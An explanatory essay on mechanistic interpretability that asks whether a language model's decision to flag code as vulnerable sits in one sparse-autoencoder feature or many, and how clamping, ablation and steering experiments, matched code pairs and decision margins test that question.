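# Whether a model's decision to report a finding sits in one feature or many, and how clamping, ablation and steering test it

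## What features are, and what localising a decision means

A finding decision is a model's judgment about whether there is something to report, such as a flaw in code, a lesion in an image, or a falsehood in a statement. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a neural network's outputs by its internal computation, look for the part of the model that controls this judgment. Ideally, they would find one internal quantity, turn it down, and see the judgment change. Often they find no such quantity and have to work out what its absence means.

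Suppose someone gives a language model a C function that copies a string into a fixed-size buffer without checking the string's length, and asks whether the code is vulnerable. Al Atiiq, Zhou and Gehrmann (2026), in *Dissecting the Black Box*, studied judgements of this kind on 472 C and C++ functions with Gemma-2-2b, a small open model from Google. The model gives a score to every word it might write next. If "vulnerable" scores higher than "safe", the verdict is "vulnerable". The difference between the two scores is the decision margin. This margin is a single number, but it need not come from a single number inside the model. A margin of 2 can come from one contribution of 2 or from two hundred contributions of 0.01, and the output looks the same in both cases.

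### Layers, positions and the residual stream

A language model cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token occupies a position. At every position the model holds a list of numbers, 2,304 of them in Gemma-2-2b, and passes it through a stack of layers, of which Gemma-2-2b has 26. A layer does not overwrite the list. It computes something and adds the result, so the list grows by accumulation. This running total is the residual stream, and its value at one layer and one position is an activation. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, writes the step schematically as

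new r = r + attention(r) + MLP(r)

The attention part brings in information from other positions. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) part, a small network that works on each position separately, transforms what is already there. Real models also rescale the numbers, which the formula leaves out. The important point is that many components add to one shared vector, and later layers work from the sum.

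For the C function, this means that the decision has no obvious location. A prompt of 300 tokens produces 7,800 activations in a 26-layer model, one per position per layer. A trace of the missing length check may first appear in an early layer, at the tokens of the copying call, and only later at the final position, where the model scores its answer. Anyone who claims to have located the decision should first state the layer and position.

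### A feature is a direction with a strength

The individual numbers in an activation are mostly poor candidates for the quantity in question. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) observed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that a single neuron in a large language model seldom corresponds to one clean property of the input. Many neurons respond to several unrelated properties. The signal for vulnerable code seems especially hard to isolate. *SAGE* (2026), which describes a vulnerability detector built on internal activations, calls it sparse, weak and entangled with whatever else the code does.

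So researchers look at directions instead. A direction is a fixed set of proportions across all 2,304 numbers, and an activation can lie far along it, a little way along it, or not at all. A feature is a direction that researchers take to represent something, such as "this code does not check a length", together with a strength on each input. If the model's representation is linear, in Elhage and colleagues' sense, the activation is the sum of the directions present, each multiplied by its strength. The hypothesis that models mostly work this way has a good deal of support. A feature's strength can still depend on the text in an arbitrarily complicated way, because only the last step, from strengths to activation, has to be a weighted sum.

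It is not entirely clear what a feature's strength means. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) found a feature in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that activates most strongly on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge and weakly on other San Francisco landmarks. They offer several possible explanations for the weak values. Strength might track the model's confidence that the concept is present, or how central the example is to the concept, or the weak values might be a defect of the method used to find the feature. A researcher who wants to switch a feature "on" has to choose a strength without knowing which explanation is right.

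### Sparse autoencoders and their dictionaries

The usual tool for finding directions is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second and much simpler network that learns to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features. For an activation a and m features,

a = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + b + e

Each d is a feature's direction, and each z is that feature's strength on this input. The directions d₁ to dₘ form the dictionary. The vector b is the bias, and e is the reconstruction error, the part of the activation that the features leave out. The dictionary and the bias are the same for every input, while the strengths and the error change.

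The SAE that Templeton and colleagues used computes the strengths by multiplying the activation by learned weights, adding a constant and replacing negative results with zero. Training jointly minimises the squared size of the error, which keeps the sum close to the real activation, and a penalty that grows with the strengths, which drives most of them to zero. Without the penalty the dictionary would be nearly arbitrary because, as Zhao explains, one could rotate a dense set of directions into another set that reconstructs the activations equally well.

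The dictionary typically has many more features than the activation has dimensions. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of roughly 1, 4 and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, and fewer than 300 features were active on an average token. The number was considerably higher in *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), which used Alibaba's open model Qwen 2.5 7B. There, an average token activated 1,455 of the dictionary's 16,384 features, or about 9%.

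The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations, which leaves up to 35% in the error term e, and a verdict can depend on that error as well as on any feature. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026) describes a set-up in which the rest of the model runs on the reconstruction alone, without e, so the verdict may shift before anyone has edited a feature. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, instead leave the error in place and change only the feature under test, so that any change in the output comes from the edit.

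There is also no single correct dictionary, so "one feature" always means one feature of a particular dictionary. If two underlying features always occur together in the training activations, the training objective cannot separate them. Zhao concludes that an SAE provides a useful set of candidate coordinates whose status still needs testing.

### Superposition, and local and distributed codes

A dictionary needs more directions than the activation has numbers because models appear to store more features than they have dimensions, an arrangement that Elhage and colleagues call superposition. A space of 2,304 dimensions has room for only 2,304 directions at right angles to one another, but for a great many more that are nearly so. The cost is interference. With directions of length one, and leaving aside the bias and the error, measuring how far the activation lies along the first direction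 gives

d₁ · a = z₁ + (d₁ · d₂)z₂ + (d₁ · d₃)z₃ + …

which is the true strength plus a little of every other active feature, in proportion to its overlap with the first.

Suppose a network represents five features as directions at equal angles in a plane. Neighbours lie 72 degrees apart, so a feature at strength 1 registers as 0.31 on each neighbour and as −0.81 on each of the other two. If only one feature is present at a time, the network can remove this interference by subtracting about a third from every reading and setting negative values to zero. This fails when several are present together, which is why rarity matters. In the experiments of Elhage and colleagues, small networks trained on artificial data stored only as many features as they had dimensions when the features were common, and stored more when the features were rare. They cautioned that it was very unclear how far results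 from such toy models carry over to real networks. Overlap also complicates editing a model, because a push along one direction shifts the readings of every feature that overlaps with it.

The question of whether a concept has its own unit is much older than language models. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) contrasted a local code, which uses one computing element for each entity, with a distributed code, which represents each entity as a pattern of activity over many elements and uses each element to represent many entities. A network with a distributed code generalises without any extra mechanism. When it learns that chimpanzees like onions, its predictions about gorillas also change, because the two patterns share elements. This overlap also makes it hard to change one item without affecting others with similar patterns.

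Searching for SAE features partly means looking for a local code inside a distributed one. The clearest successes are features that respond to a single word and its variants. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) compare these features to "grandmother cells", hypothetical neurons that each stand for one person. Reaching a verdict about a whole function is very different from responding to a single word.

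Whether a decision is local or distributed depends on the units one counts in. Hinton, in *Lecture on Distributed Representations and Coarse Coding*, defines "distributed" as a many-to-many relation between two kinds of representation, such as concepts and neurons. He compares the word to "moving", which also means little without a frame of reference. A decision might involve two thousand neurons but depend on only one SAE feature, or on thirty features if the SAE has a larger dictionary. The answer also depends on scale. The 1986 chapter describes its codes as "local at a global scale but global at a local scale", because each kind of thing has its own module but is represented by a pattern spread across that module. Similarly, a decision can depend on one layer but involve many features there.

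### Four claims that sound alike

Researchers intervene on features to learn which ones matter. Clamping fixes a feature's strength at a chosen value while the model runs. Ablation removes a feature's contribution by setting its strength to zero, to its average, or to its value on another input. Steering adds the same multiple of a direction to the activation on every input, whatever the feature's current strength. In the notation above, clamping at a value c adds (c − z)d to the activation, ablation to zero adds −zd, and steering adds αd for a chosen α.

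Suppose an SAE feature activates strongly on code with missing length checks. Such a feature is plausible, since Templeton and colleagues found features that respond both to vulnerable code and to discussions of vulnerabilities. Someone who says the model's verdict "is in" that feature could mean four different things.

Localising a decision to a feature could mean that the feature predicts the verdict, so it is strong when the model answers "vulnerable" and weak when it answers "safe". Observation alone can establish this. *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation* (2026) uses separate experiments for observation and causation. The first uses a probe, a simple classifier that takes activations as input, to show where in the model activations distinguish safe from vulnerable code. The second zeroes attention heads one at a time to see which of them change the model's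 preference.

The second experiment matters because statistics from natural inputs do not in general determine the effect of an edit, as Guo and colleagues prove for a broad class of models. Natural inputs reveal how the output responds only along the directions in which activations vary. An edit can push the activation in some other direction, and two models that agree on every natural input could respond to that push in opposite ways. Guo and colleagues illustrate this with Gemma-2-9B completing "In Turkey, people commonly speak", an example they selected after the main analysis. Ablating the feature ranked first by association barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. In *Interpretability without actionability*, 3,695 features were significantly associated with cases that contained a hazard, yet clamping the top 20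 at their average strength on correctly flagged cases corrected none of the model's 79 misses.

A stronger claim is that the feature is necessary, meaning that the model no longer answers "vulnerable" without it. Ablation tests this, and the result can depend on the dictionary as well as the model. When Cho and colleagues deleted single-word features, the model's score for the word fell in 178 of 208 combinations of layer, model and dictionary. But with one family of SAEs, the word returned to within a factor of two of its old rank 96–98% of the time. On the same base model, deleting features from other families had a lasting effect.

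A feature is sufficient if turning it up, with everything else left alone, makes the model answer "vulnerable" about code it would otherwise have passed as safe. Clamping and steering test this. Zhao cautions that such an edit may bypass the upstream computation that normally produces the feature. The edit shows what the feature's direction can do in that context, which may differ from what happens when the model reads real code.

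A feature can be necessary for a decision without being sufficient for it, or the reverse, even in very simple cases. Suppose two features each have strength 1 on a flawed function and 0 on a sound one, and the decision margin is the sum of their strengths minus a threshold.

| Function and edit | Margin with threshold 1.5 | Margin with threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed, no edit | +0.5 | +1.5 |
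| Flawed, one feature set to 0 | −0.5 (verdict flips) | +0.5 |
| Sound, no edit | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| Sound, one feature set to 1 | −0.5 | +0.5 (verdict flips) |
| Sound, one feature set to 2 | +0.5 (verdict flips) | +1.5 (verdict flips) |

With the higher threshold, each feature is necessary but not sufficient at its ordinary strength, while with the lower threshold each is sufficient but not necessary. Both features predict the verdict perfectly at both thresholds. The bottom row shows how an experimenter could be misled. With the threshold at 1.5, ablating one feature and then clamping it at twice its ordinary strength flips the verdict in both directions. An experimenter who tests only that feature may well conclude that the decision depends on it alone, although the other feature has the same effect.

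The remaining claim is that only this feature carries the verdict. If so, the verdict should not change when an experimenter holds the feature's strength fixed and varies the other features and the reconstruction error as much as they vary across real inputs. Experiments on the feature alone cannot establish this. Zhao makes the same point about activation patching, in which an experimenter copies an activation from one run of the model into another. A patch that restores a behaviour does not prove that the patched variable is its unique cause, since the model may contain redundant routes to the same output.

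A decision is localised in one feature if that feature is its only carrier. The other claims follow from this. If the verdict depends on nothing in a layer except one feature's strength, that strength predicts the verdict, and setting it to the value it had on a function the model judged differently must flip the answer. The converse does not hold, as the table shows, so evidence that a feature predicts the verdict, that it is necessary, or even both together with an effect from strong clamping, does not establish localisation. A localisation claim must also specify the layer, dictionary and inputs, because a verdict that passes through a single feature in one layer may involve dozens in the next.

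Researchers call a verdict distributed when it depends on many features of a given dictionary and no single feature determines it. Localisation also fails if the verdict depends on just two features, or on the part of the activation that the dictionary leaves out.

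## Why a decision may be spread over many features

A verdict can depend on several features in different ways, and each way gives different results when someone edits one feature at a time. Three invented verdicts illustrate this. Each is "vulnerable" when the decision margin m is above zero, and each has m = 2 on a flawed function.

### Three toy verdicts

The first verdict adds up weak evidence from 20 features:

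m = −4 + 0.3(f₁ + f₂ + … + f₂₀)

On a flawed function every feature has strength 1, so the margin is −4 + 6 = 2. On a sound function every feature is at 0 and the margin is −4. Removing one feature from the flawed case lowers the margin to 1.7. Removing six lowers it to 0.2, and removing a seventh flips the verdict. To flip the sound case, a single feature would have to supply all 4 missing points at 0.3 per unit of strength, so it would need more than 13 times its normal strength.

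The second verdict is redundant, because either of two features is enough:

m = −1 + 3 max(f₁, f₂)

One feature might respond to an unchecked copying call and the other to a programmer's comment admitting that the buffer can overflow. The third verdict is joint, because it needs both features:

m = −1 + 3 min(f₁, f₂)

One feature might indicate that an attacker controls the string, and another that the buffer has a fixed size. Neither fact alone makes the code vulnerable.

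In the table, removing a feature sets it to 0 and raising it sets it to 1.

| Case and edit | Summed | Redundant | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed, no edit | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| Flawed, remove one | +1.7 | +2 | −1 (flips) |
| Flawed, remove all | −4 (flips) | −1 (flips) | −1 (flips) |
| Sound, no edit | −4 | −1 | −1 |
| Sound, raise one | −3.7 | +2 (flips) | −1 |
| Sound, raise all | +2 (flips) | +2 (flips) | +2 (flips) |

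Editing the whole group flips every verdict in both directions, so it cannot distinguish the three arrangements. Editing single features can distinguish them, but each test is misleading on its own. In the redundant verdict, ablating either feature alone has no effect, so someone who tests them one at a time may discard both. In the joint verdict, ablating f₁ flips the answer, although f₂ matters just as much. Raising f₁ on the sound function would show that f₁ is not enough, since no strength of f₁ flips that verdict while f₂ is at 0.

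The results also depend on the input. If a flawed function activates only f₁, the redundant verdict behaves as though it depended on f₁ alone. If a sound function already activates f₂, raising f₁ flips the joint verdict.

One calculation separates the three verdicts: the margin with both features present, minus the margin with only the first, minus the margin with only the second, plus the margin with neither. For two features of the summed verdict, with the other 18 left at 1, this gives 2 − 1.7 − 1.7 + 1.4 = 0. The redundant verdict gives −3 and the joint verdict +3. A nonzero result means the two features interact, so their separate effects do not add up to their combined effect.

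### How nearly real features add up

Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, ran a larger version of this calculation on the open models Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B. For each prompt, they took the 16 strongest SAE features at one layer and position and removed random subsets of them, holding the rest of the activation fixed, including the reconstruction error. They fitted a formula that gives each feature one constant effect, and measured how much of the variation in the output it left unexplained on subsets not used in the fit. If all subsets were equally likely, such a formula would leave no variance unexplained in the summed toy verdict and a third unexplained in each of the other two.

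The median share missed was between 1.5% and 8.2% across six simple behaviours, such as copying a name or making a verb agree with its subject. The summed verdict is therefore the closest of the three toy verdicts to what these models do. Features still interacted, though. The median share was above zero in all 57 combinations of model, layer and behaviour that Ma and colleagues tested, and adding terms for pairs of features improved the ranking of subsets in all 18 main comparisons.

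The formula can miss only a small share of the variance even when the evidence is not evenly spread. If the output depended on just one of the 16 features, for example, it would miss nothing. The share also depends on the layer. For factual recall in Llama-3.1 8B, the formula missed 28% of the variance in an early layer and 9% in a late one. Part of this decline has little to do with the features, since arbitrary rotations of the same 16 directions mostly showed it too. A late edit passes through less of the model. At any given layer, though, the effects of the SAE's own features came closer to adding up than those of the rotated ones. For verb agreement in Mistral-7B, the formula missed 2.2% of the variance with the SAE's features and 12% with the rotated ones.

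The effects of steering added up much less neatly. Ma and colleagues took 16 published steering features for Llama-3.1 8B, each in a different layer, and added them in 1,024 combinations while the model answered 1,400 multiple-choice questions. Assuming that each feature had a constant effect left 64% of the variance in accuracy unexplained, and adding terms for pairs of features reduced this to 39%. Accuracy may exaggerate the problem, because each question has its own threshold between a right and a wrong answer. Even so, summing the effects of steering with each feature alone could give a badly wrong estimate of their combined effect.

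The effect of a single feature can also change from one prompt to the next. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed the same feature in many contexts in Gemma-2-2b and recorded how the scores of possible next words changed. Few features pushed the scores in one consistent direction. Features tied to stored facts, such as the country a city is in, more often had somewhat structured effects, though usually along several directions. Features involved in copying a word or applying a rule from the prompt mostly had scattered effects, which makes sense if the copied word differs each time.

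A decision to report a finding probably involves some features that draw on stored knowledge and others that depend on the prompt. The model needs stored knowledge to recognise a dangerous call, but the prompt determines whether it must answer "vulnerable", "yes" or "B". A feature that helps turn a suspicion into an answer could therefore make different words more likely under different instructions, and a test with a single answer format would not reveal this.

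### Splitting and absorption

Some of the spread comes from the SAE's dictionary rather than the model. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied how models represent a word's first letter, since the correct answer is known for every word. They compared SAE features with a linear probe, which looks for one direction in the activation. No SAE had a set of single features that matched the probe.

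One reason is feature splitting, in which a dictionary divides a concept among several features. In one dictionary for Gemma-2-2b, one feature responded to tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another to tokens starting with a capital "L". A classifier that could use both features did clearly better than one that could use only the better feature. A dictionary might split missing length checks in the same way, with one feature for string copies, one for array writes and one for data read from a network. Removing the string-copy feature could then flip the verdict on functions that copy strings without changing it on the others. The verdicts across the whole set of functions would depend on several features, even though the verdict on each function depended on only one.

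Absorption is harder to notice. Chanin and colleagues found a feature in layer 3 of Gemma-2-2b that looked like a good detector of words starting with "s", but it stayed at zero on "short". Another feature, which responds to "short" and its variants, was active instead. Its direction was only about a fifth as aligned with the probe's "starts with S" direction as the main feature's was. But it was about five times as strong on "short" as the main feature was on other words, so it contributed a similar amount of first-letter evidence. Ablating it had by far the largest effect on the model's spelling of "short". After the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from its direction, ablating what remained had no significant effect.

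The penalty that makes an SAE sparse causes this. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are perpendicular directions of length one, each present at strength 1 in the word "short". A dictionary that keeps them separate needs two active features with a total strength of 2. A dictionary that replaces "short" with a direction halfway between the two needs only one active feature, with a strength of about 1.41. Its reconstruction is equally exact because the word "short" always starts with "s".

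Chanin and colleagues reproduced this in a toy model with four true features. When the four occurred independently, the SAE recovered each of them. When one occurred only in the presence of another, the broader feature's detector stopped firing wherever the narrower feature was present, and the narrower feature's direction came to include the broader one's. They also found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, and more often in wider and sparser ones, so a larger dictionary does not fix the problem. Their measure probably undercounts absorption, because it only includes cases where the main feature is completely inactive and a single other feature dominates.

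If this happened with a finding decision, a feature labelled "vulnerable code" could fail to activate on the most familiar kind of vulnerable code. Suppose the feature for a particular unsafe copying function had absorbed the vulnerability direction. The "vulnerable code" feature would then already be at zero on calls to that function, so ablating it there would change nothing. How often this happens with judgments, as opposed to first letters, is an open question.

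The number of features involved can also vary greatly with the type of SAE. Hoang and colleagues searched for the smallest set of features that could transfer a city's country from one prompt to another. Starting from 5,000 records, the search selected 12,900 features in one SAE and 2,828 in another, although both SAEs had about 65,000 features and were applied to the same layer of the same model. Many of the selected features presumably serve only certain cities or countries.

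### Concepts that fill more than a line

A concept may also need more than one direction. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) define a multi-dimensional feature as a function that assigns each input a point in a small space, such as a plane. They call the feature reducible if some rotation and shift of that space separates it into parts that vary independently, such as latitude and longitude, or into parts that are never active together, such as breeds of dog. Otherwise it is irreducible, and splitting it into one-dimensional features loses something.

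The days of the week come close to this. Engels and colleagues found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent them in order around a circle. A day at angle θ has coordinates cos θ and sin θ, which are not independent and can both be nonzero at once. Interventions in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B indicated that the models use such circles to work out, for instance, which day comes two days after Monday.

When a model represents a variable as a circle, an SAE is likely to learn a cluster of similar features for it, each covering a short stretch of the circle. Two directions are enough to span the circle's plane, but nearly every point would then need both to be active, which the sparsity penalty discourages. Engels and colleagues used this clustering to find circles by grouping dictionary directions that point in similar ways and plotting what each group reconstructs.

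Researchers disagree about whether the points between the days mean anything. Engels and colleagues reported that phrases for early and late times of day shift the representation towards the neighbouring day, which suggests a continuous scale. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, argue that the circle is seven separate states. In Llama-3.1-8B, clock times moved activations at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved them about as far as clock times did. Pushing an activation along the circle had almost no effect on the hour the model predicted, but pushing it in a direction off the circle shifted the prediction by an hour or two.

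Gupta and colleagues also moved an early activation around the circle at constant speed. The model's output changed little near each day and quickly in between. If a verdict depends on states like these, a small edit may do nothing and a slightly larger one may change the answer, so a weak edit that has no effect is poor evidence that a direction is irrelevant. A model could conceivably represent the severity of a flaw along a curve or as a set of states, in which case removing one feature of the cluster would leave its neighbours in place. Neither study looked at verdicts about flaws, so this still needs checking for decisions to report a finding.

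### Other positions, other layers and the reconstruction error

So far we have considered features at one layer and position, but the same evidence can be at several positions, or at different positions in different layers. In Gemma-2-2b, Chanin and colleagues could not measure absorption beyond layer 17 of 26, because attention had by then moved the information about the word's first letter from the word itself to the final position. Ablating features at the word had little effect beyond that layer because the edit came too late, not because the features were unimportant.

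A model reading a C function may hold evidence of a missing length check at several positions, such as the copying call, the end of that line and the closing brace, and attention could read all of them when the model answers. The verdict would then be redundant across positions rather than features, and ablating the evidence at the copying call would leave the other copies intact. Even if there were only one copy, later parts of the model might hide the loss by making up for the removed evidence, an effect called self-repair.

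Evidence can also be missing from the dictionary. Claflin (2026), in *Feature Integration Spaces*, trained an SAE with 50,000 features on the middle layer of OpenLLaMA-3B, then trained a second network to predict the SAE's reconstruction error from the SAE's own features. The second network reduced the error on held-out text by 23%, which should not be possible if the error were only noise. The error also affected the model's output. Running the model on the SAE's reconstruction changed its next-word probabilities about three times as much as a comparable random error did, and adding the predicted part reduced this to about twice as much.

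Claflin takes these results as evidence that networks encode combinations of features separately from the features themselves. That claim has weaker support than the more modest finding that the error contains structure that affects outputs. A plain weighted sum of features provided about 95% of the correction, which a larger dictionary might have captured anyway, and the test for an interaction rests mainly on one feature in one model, with a p-value of 0.027. But even the modest finding means that an ablation test could mislead. Suppose the dictionary for the summed toy verdict contained only six of the 20 features and the other 14 fell into the error. Ablating all six would leave a margin of 0.2, so the verdict would not flip even though the experimenter had removed every relevant feature in the dictionary.

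Hoang and colleagues left the error out of both the edited and the unedited run. The difference between the runs therefore comes from the feature alone, but both runs lack whatever the error contributed to the model.

### When the wording changes

The features that carry the evidence may also change with the prompt's phrasing. In *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, Mei and Ma (2026) altered each of 1,000 short prompts in six ways. Four of the changes added text around the original: an irrelevant sentence, a competing task, an instruction about how to respond, or a formatting label. The other two inserted punctuation or replaced a minor word. They compared the features active at the same word before and after each change, using 27 SAEs from eight models.

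When material was added to a prompt, only 36% to 39% of the features active in either version were active in both, compared with 69% for punctuation changes and 78% for replaced words. The changes were also systematic. Mei and Ma selected up to 20 features per prompt that had changed strongly and in a consistent direction. These features moved in the expected direction 95% of the time on new alterations of the same kind, compared with 76% for random features from the same pool of candidates.

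To find out when such changes affect a decision, Mei and Ma trained a linear classifier, which they call a readout, to judge from SAE features whether a request was harmful. They used 1,800 prompts, half harmful and half benign, and built one readout for Gemma 3 4B and one for Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted the readouts to unaltered prompts only and then froze them. The fitting procedure favoured weights of zero, yet the readouts used 415 and 862 features. Each readout adds up weighted features by design, so the experiment can show how a decision made this way fails, but not whether the model itself judges harmfulness this way.

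In this study the margin is positive when the readout is correct. If feature i changes by δᵢ, in the readout's scaled units, and has weight wᵢ in the score for "harmful", then

new margin = old margin + y(w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + …)

where y is +1 for a harmful request and −1 for a benign one. The readout fails when the signed sum uses up the old margin. The total amount of movement among the features is a different quantity. In the summed toy verdict, lowering ten features by 0.5 and raising the other ten by 0.5 moves all 20 and leaves the margin at 2. Lowering seven features by 1 involves less movement in total and flips the verdict. A flawed function with only 15 active features has a margin of 0.5 to start with, and losing two of them is enough.

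Consistent with this, the alterations changed between 4.2% and 9.5% of the readouts' decisions, depending on the model and the type of alteration. Mei and Ma then used five altered versions of each prompt to predict whether a readout that was right on the original would fail on at least two of ten further versions. They scored the predictions by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failing case is ranked as riskier than a randomly chosen non-failing one, so 0.5 is chance.

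| Basis of the prediction | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Signed shift alone | 0.785 | 0.705 |
| Original margin alone | 0.863 | 0.901 |
| Original margin and signed shift of the selected features | 0.935 | 0.958 |
| Original margin and signed shift of all features | 0.965 | 0.964 |

The size of the feature changes barely helped to identify the readout's errors. Reviewing the 20% of Gemma cases in which the selected features changed most would have caught 18.8% of the errors, about as many as a random choice. Reviewing the 20% with the smallest remaining margin would have caught 94.1%. Both rankings by remaining margin, the one in the table and the one used here, require the correct label, so they are more useful for explaining failures than for preventing them in use.

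Within a single case, the change was fairly concentrated. For each prompt and type of alteration, Mei and Ma also picked the 20 features that had contributed most to the shift in the first five versions. On new versions, these accounted for 94% of the total absolute contribution in Gemma and 92% in Llama. The features selected only for consistent movement, without using the readout's weights, accounted for 43% and 56%. Restoring those features to their original values reversed about 72% of the errors in both models, but this changed only the readout's inputs, not the language model.

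The relevant features differed between types of alteration. Features selected for the same type of alteration explained 58% of the variance in score changes in Gemma and 63% in Llama, while features selected for another type explained 44% and 49%. An experimenter who finds 20 influential features with one phrasing of "is this code vulnerable?" should therefore repeat the search with other phrasings before concluding that those 20 carry the verdict.

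## Measuring the decision and choosing features to test

Before editing any feature, an experimenter has to choose how to measure the model's decision, which inputs to use, where in the model to intervene, and what result would show that a feature controls the decision. An experimenter who makes these choices afterwards can usually find some layer, phrasing and intervention strength at which some feature appears to control the decision.

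### From a verdict to a margin

The prompt should force a choice between two answers, such as "vulnerable" and "safe", so that their scores give a decision margin. An answer may correspond to several tokens, with and without a capital letter or a leading space. Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, tested SAE features on multiple-choice questions with Gemma 3 1B and 4B, and pooled the scores of an answer's single-token spellings:

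pooled score = log(exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + …)

If "vulnerable" and "Vulnerable" both score 2.0 and "safe" scores 2.4, the pooled score for the "vulnerable" answer is 2.69 and its margin over "safe" is +0.29. Comparing only the lowercase words gives a margin of −0.4 and the opposite verdict. Either rule is defensible if the experimenter uses it throughout.

Nourbakhsh and colleagues defined their margin as the correct answer's score minus that of the strongest wrong answer, which suits a study of errors. For a decision to report a finding, this margin would hide an edit that pushes the model towards "vulnerable" on every function. The edit would raise the margin on flawed functions and lower it on sound ones, so the average change may be close to zero. Subtracting the "safe" score from the "vulnerable" score on every input keeps the effect visible. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability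 is Not Causality*, use a margin of this kind for true-or-false verdicts and count a flip when its sign changes.

Some verdicts flip without any edit. *Exact on Paper* (2026) measures how often graded answers change when a server restarts, handles the same requests in a different order, or uses shortcuts that in theory should not change the output. Under such shortcuts, 70% of the flips came from the tenth of items with the smallest gaps between the model's top two tokens. Running the unedited inputs twice gives a baseline flip rate, which is worth reporting along with the starting margins. An edit that lowers every margin by 0.5 flips no verdicts if the margins all start above 1, but many if they start near zero.

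### Pairs that differ only in the flaw

In a matched pair, the two inputs are identical except for the thing to be found, such as a missing length check. Vulnerability datasets usually pair a function from before a security fix with the version after it, but these pairs rarely match perfectly. Fixes tend to add code, so a feature that tracks code length would differ reliably between the two versions. *Mitigating fix reversal* (2026) reports that vulnerability detectors tend to rate the fixed version as more vulnerable, and that the problem worsens as fixes add more code. Some functions are also vulnerable only because of the code that calls them, so the label depends on code the model never sees. An experimenter can avoid much of this by writing their own pairs, for example by replacing the length check with a harmless statement of the same length.

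The model also has to give the two versions different verdicts, and often it does not. Wiryadi (2026), in *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses*, asked five open code models (7 to 33 billion parameters) whether Python functions were vulnerable. On real vulnerabilities and their fixes, the models wrote the same word for both versions in 72–97% of cases, depending on the model and prompt, and were right about both in only 1–13%.

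A model's activations can contain information about a flaw even when its written answer is the same with or without the flaw. Wiryadi trained a linear probe for each model on pairs with four types of weakness, such as SQL injection, and tested it on types absent from the training data. On 147 vulnerabilities whose fix changed a single function, the probes ranked the vulnerable version above the fixed one in 61–67% of cases. The 95% intervals for all five models lay above the 50% expected by chance.

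*When Models Know but Can't Linearly Say* (2026) tests eight models on pairs of C functions, in which one version is vulnerable. It finds a modest signal in the models' activations, which is better for ranking the two versions than for classifying one function alone. A probe of the activations has a smaller advantage over the models' own scores than over their written answers. When the models reasoned step by step first, their scores for "yes" ranked the vulnerable version higher in 45–58% of pairs. The probe did better in every model, but significantly better in only one. On single functions, with code length controlled for, the best linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.648, and a small nonlinear probe did no better.

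Wiryadi did not edit the activations, so it is unclear what the signal does inside the model. It might move the margin without changing its sign, or it might not influence the answer. A feature that carries this signal could therefore score well in a search based on the true labels without controlling the verdict. The search should instead compare functions that the model judged differently, whether or not it judged them correctly, and the main test should use pairs whose two versions received different verdicts. If such pairs are as rare as in Wiryadi's data, 500 pairs might yield only a few dozen in which the model is right about both versions.

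Even these correct pairs may be accidents. *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (2026) argues that scores on paired benchmarks mostly reflect how often a model says "vulnerable". A model that ignored the code and flagged a random share p of functions would get both members of a pair right with probability p(1 − p), which is 25% for p = 0.5 and 9% for p = 0.9. Wiryadi's best figure for written verdicts is 13%, below the 25% that coin tosses would achieve. Asking the question again in different words, and keeping only the pairs whose verdicts don't change, would remove some of the accidents.

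### Layer, position, data and threshold

The choice of layer often depends on which SAEs exist. Tiwari and colleagues used layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B because an SAE was available there, next to the layer where earlier probes had been most accurate. Position needs more thought, because the method that ranks the features should read the same positions that the experimenter will edit. Guo and colleagues found that in three of their four models, a probe that read only the final position implied no effect for about a third of the selected features, even though ablating them had a non-negligible estimated effect. Almost none of these features were ever active at the final position.

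The chosen features then need testing on new data. Nourbakhsh and colleagues divided their questions roughly 60/20/20 into parts for discovering features, validating the choice and final testing. They showed each question in three templates and four answer orders, but kept all versions of a question in the same part. With code, both members of a pair should go in the same part, along with everything else from the same project. Wiryadi grouped the data by project to keep related examples out of different parts.

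The experimenter should also write down the flip rate that would count as control. A claim that the decision is localised in one feature requires that, in nearly every pair with two different verdicts, the verdict flips when the feature is set to its strength in the other member. A claim of partial control can require fewer flips, but beating random features is not enough. In the study by Nourbakhsh and colleagues, editing selected features in the question and answer options corrected 0.189% of initially wrong answers, against 0.058% for random features. The difference was statistically significant, but the correction rate was far too low to count as control.

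A small test set cannot support a strong claim that an edit has no effect on verdicts. If an edit flips none of 30 verdicts, the true flip rate could still be as high as 9.5% at 95% confidence. If it flips none of 300, that upper limit falls to 1%.

### Control features and intact answers

Any large enough edit may change an answer, so the experimenter applies the same intervention to control features that are active on the same inputs. Most features are inactive on any given token, so if the controls are chosen from the whole dictionary, almost any candidate will seem to have a large effect by comparison. Nourbakhsh and colleagues chose their controls from features active on the test inputs.

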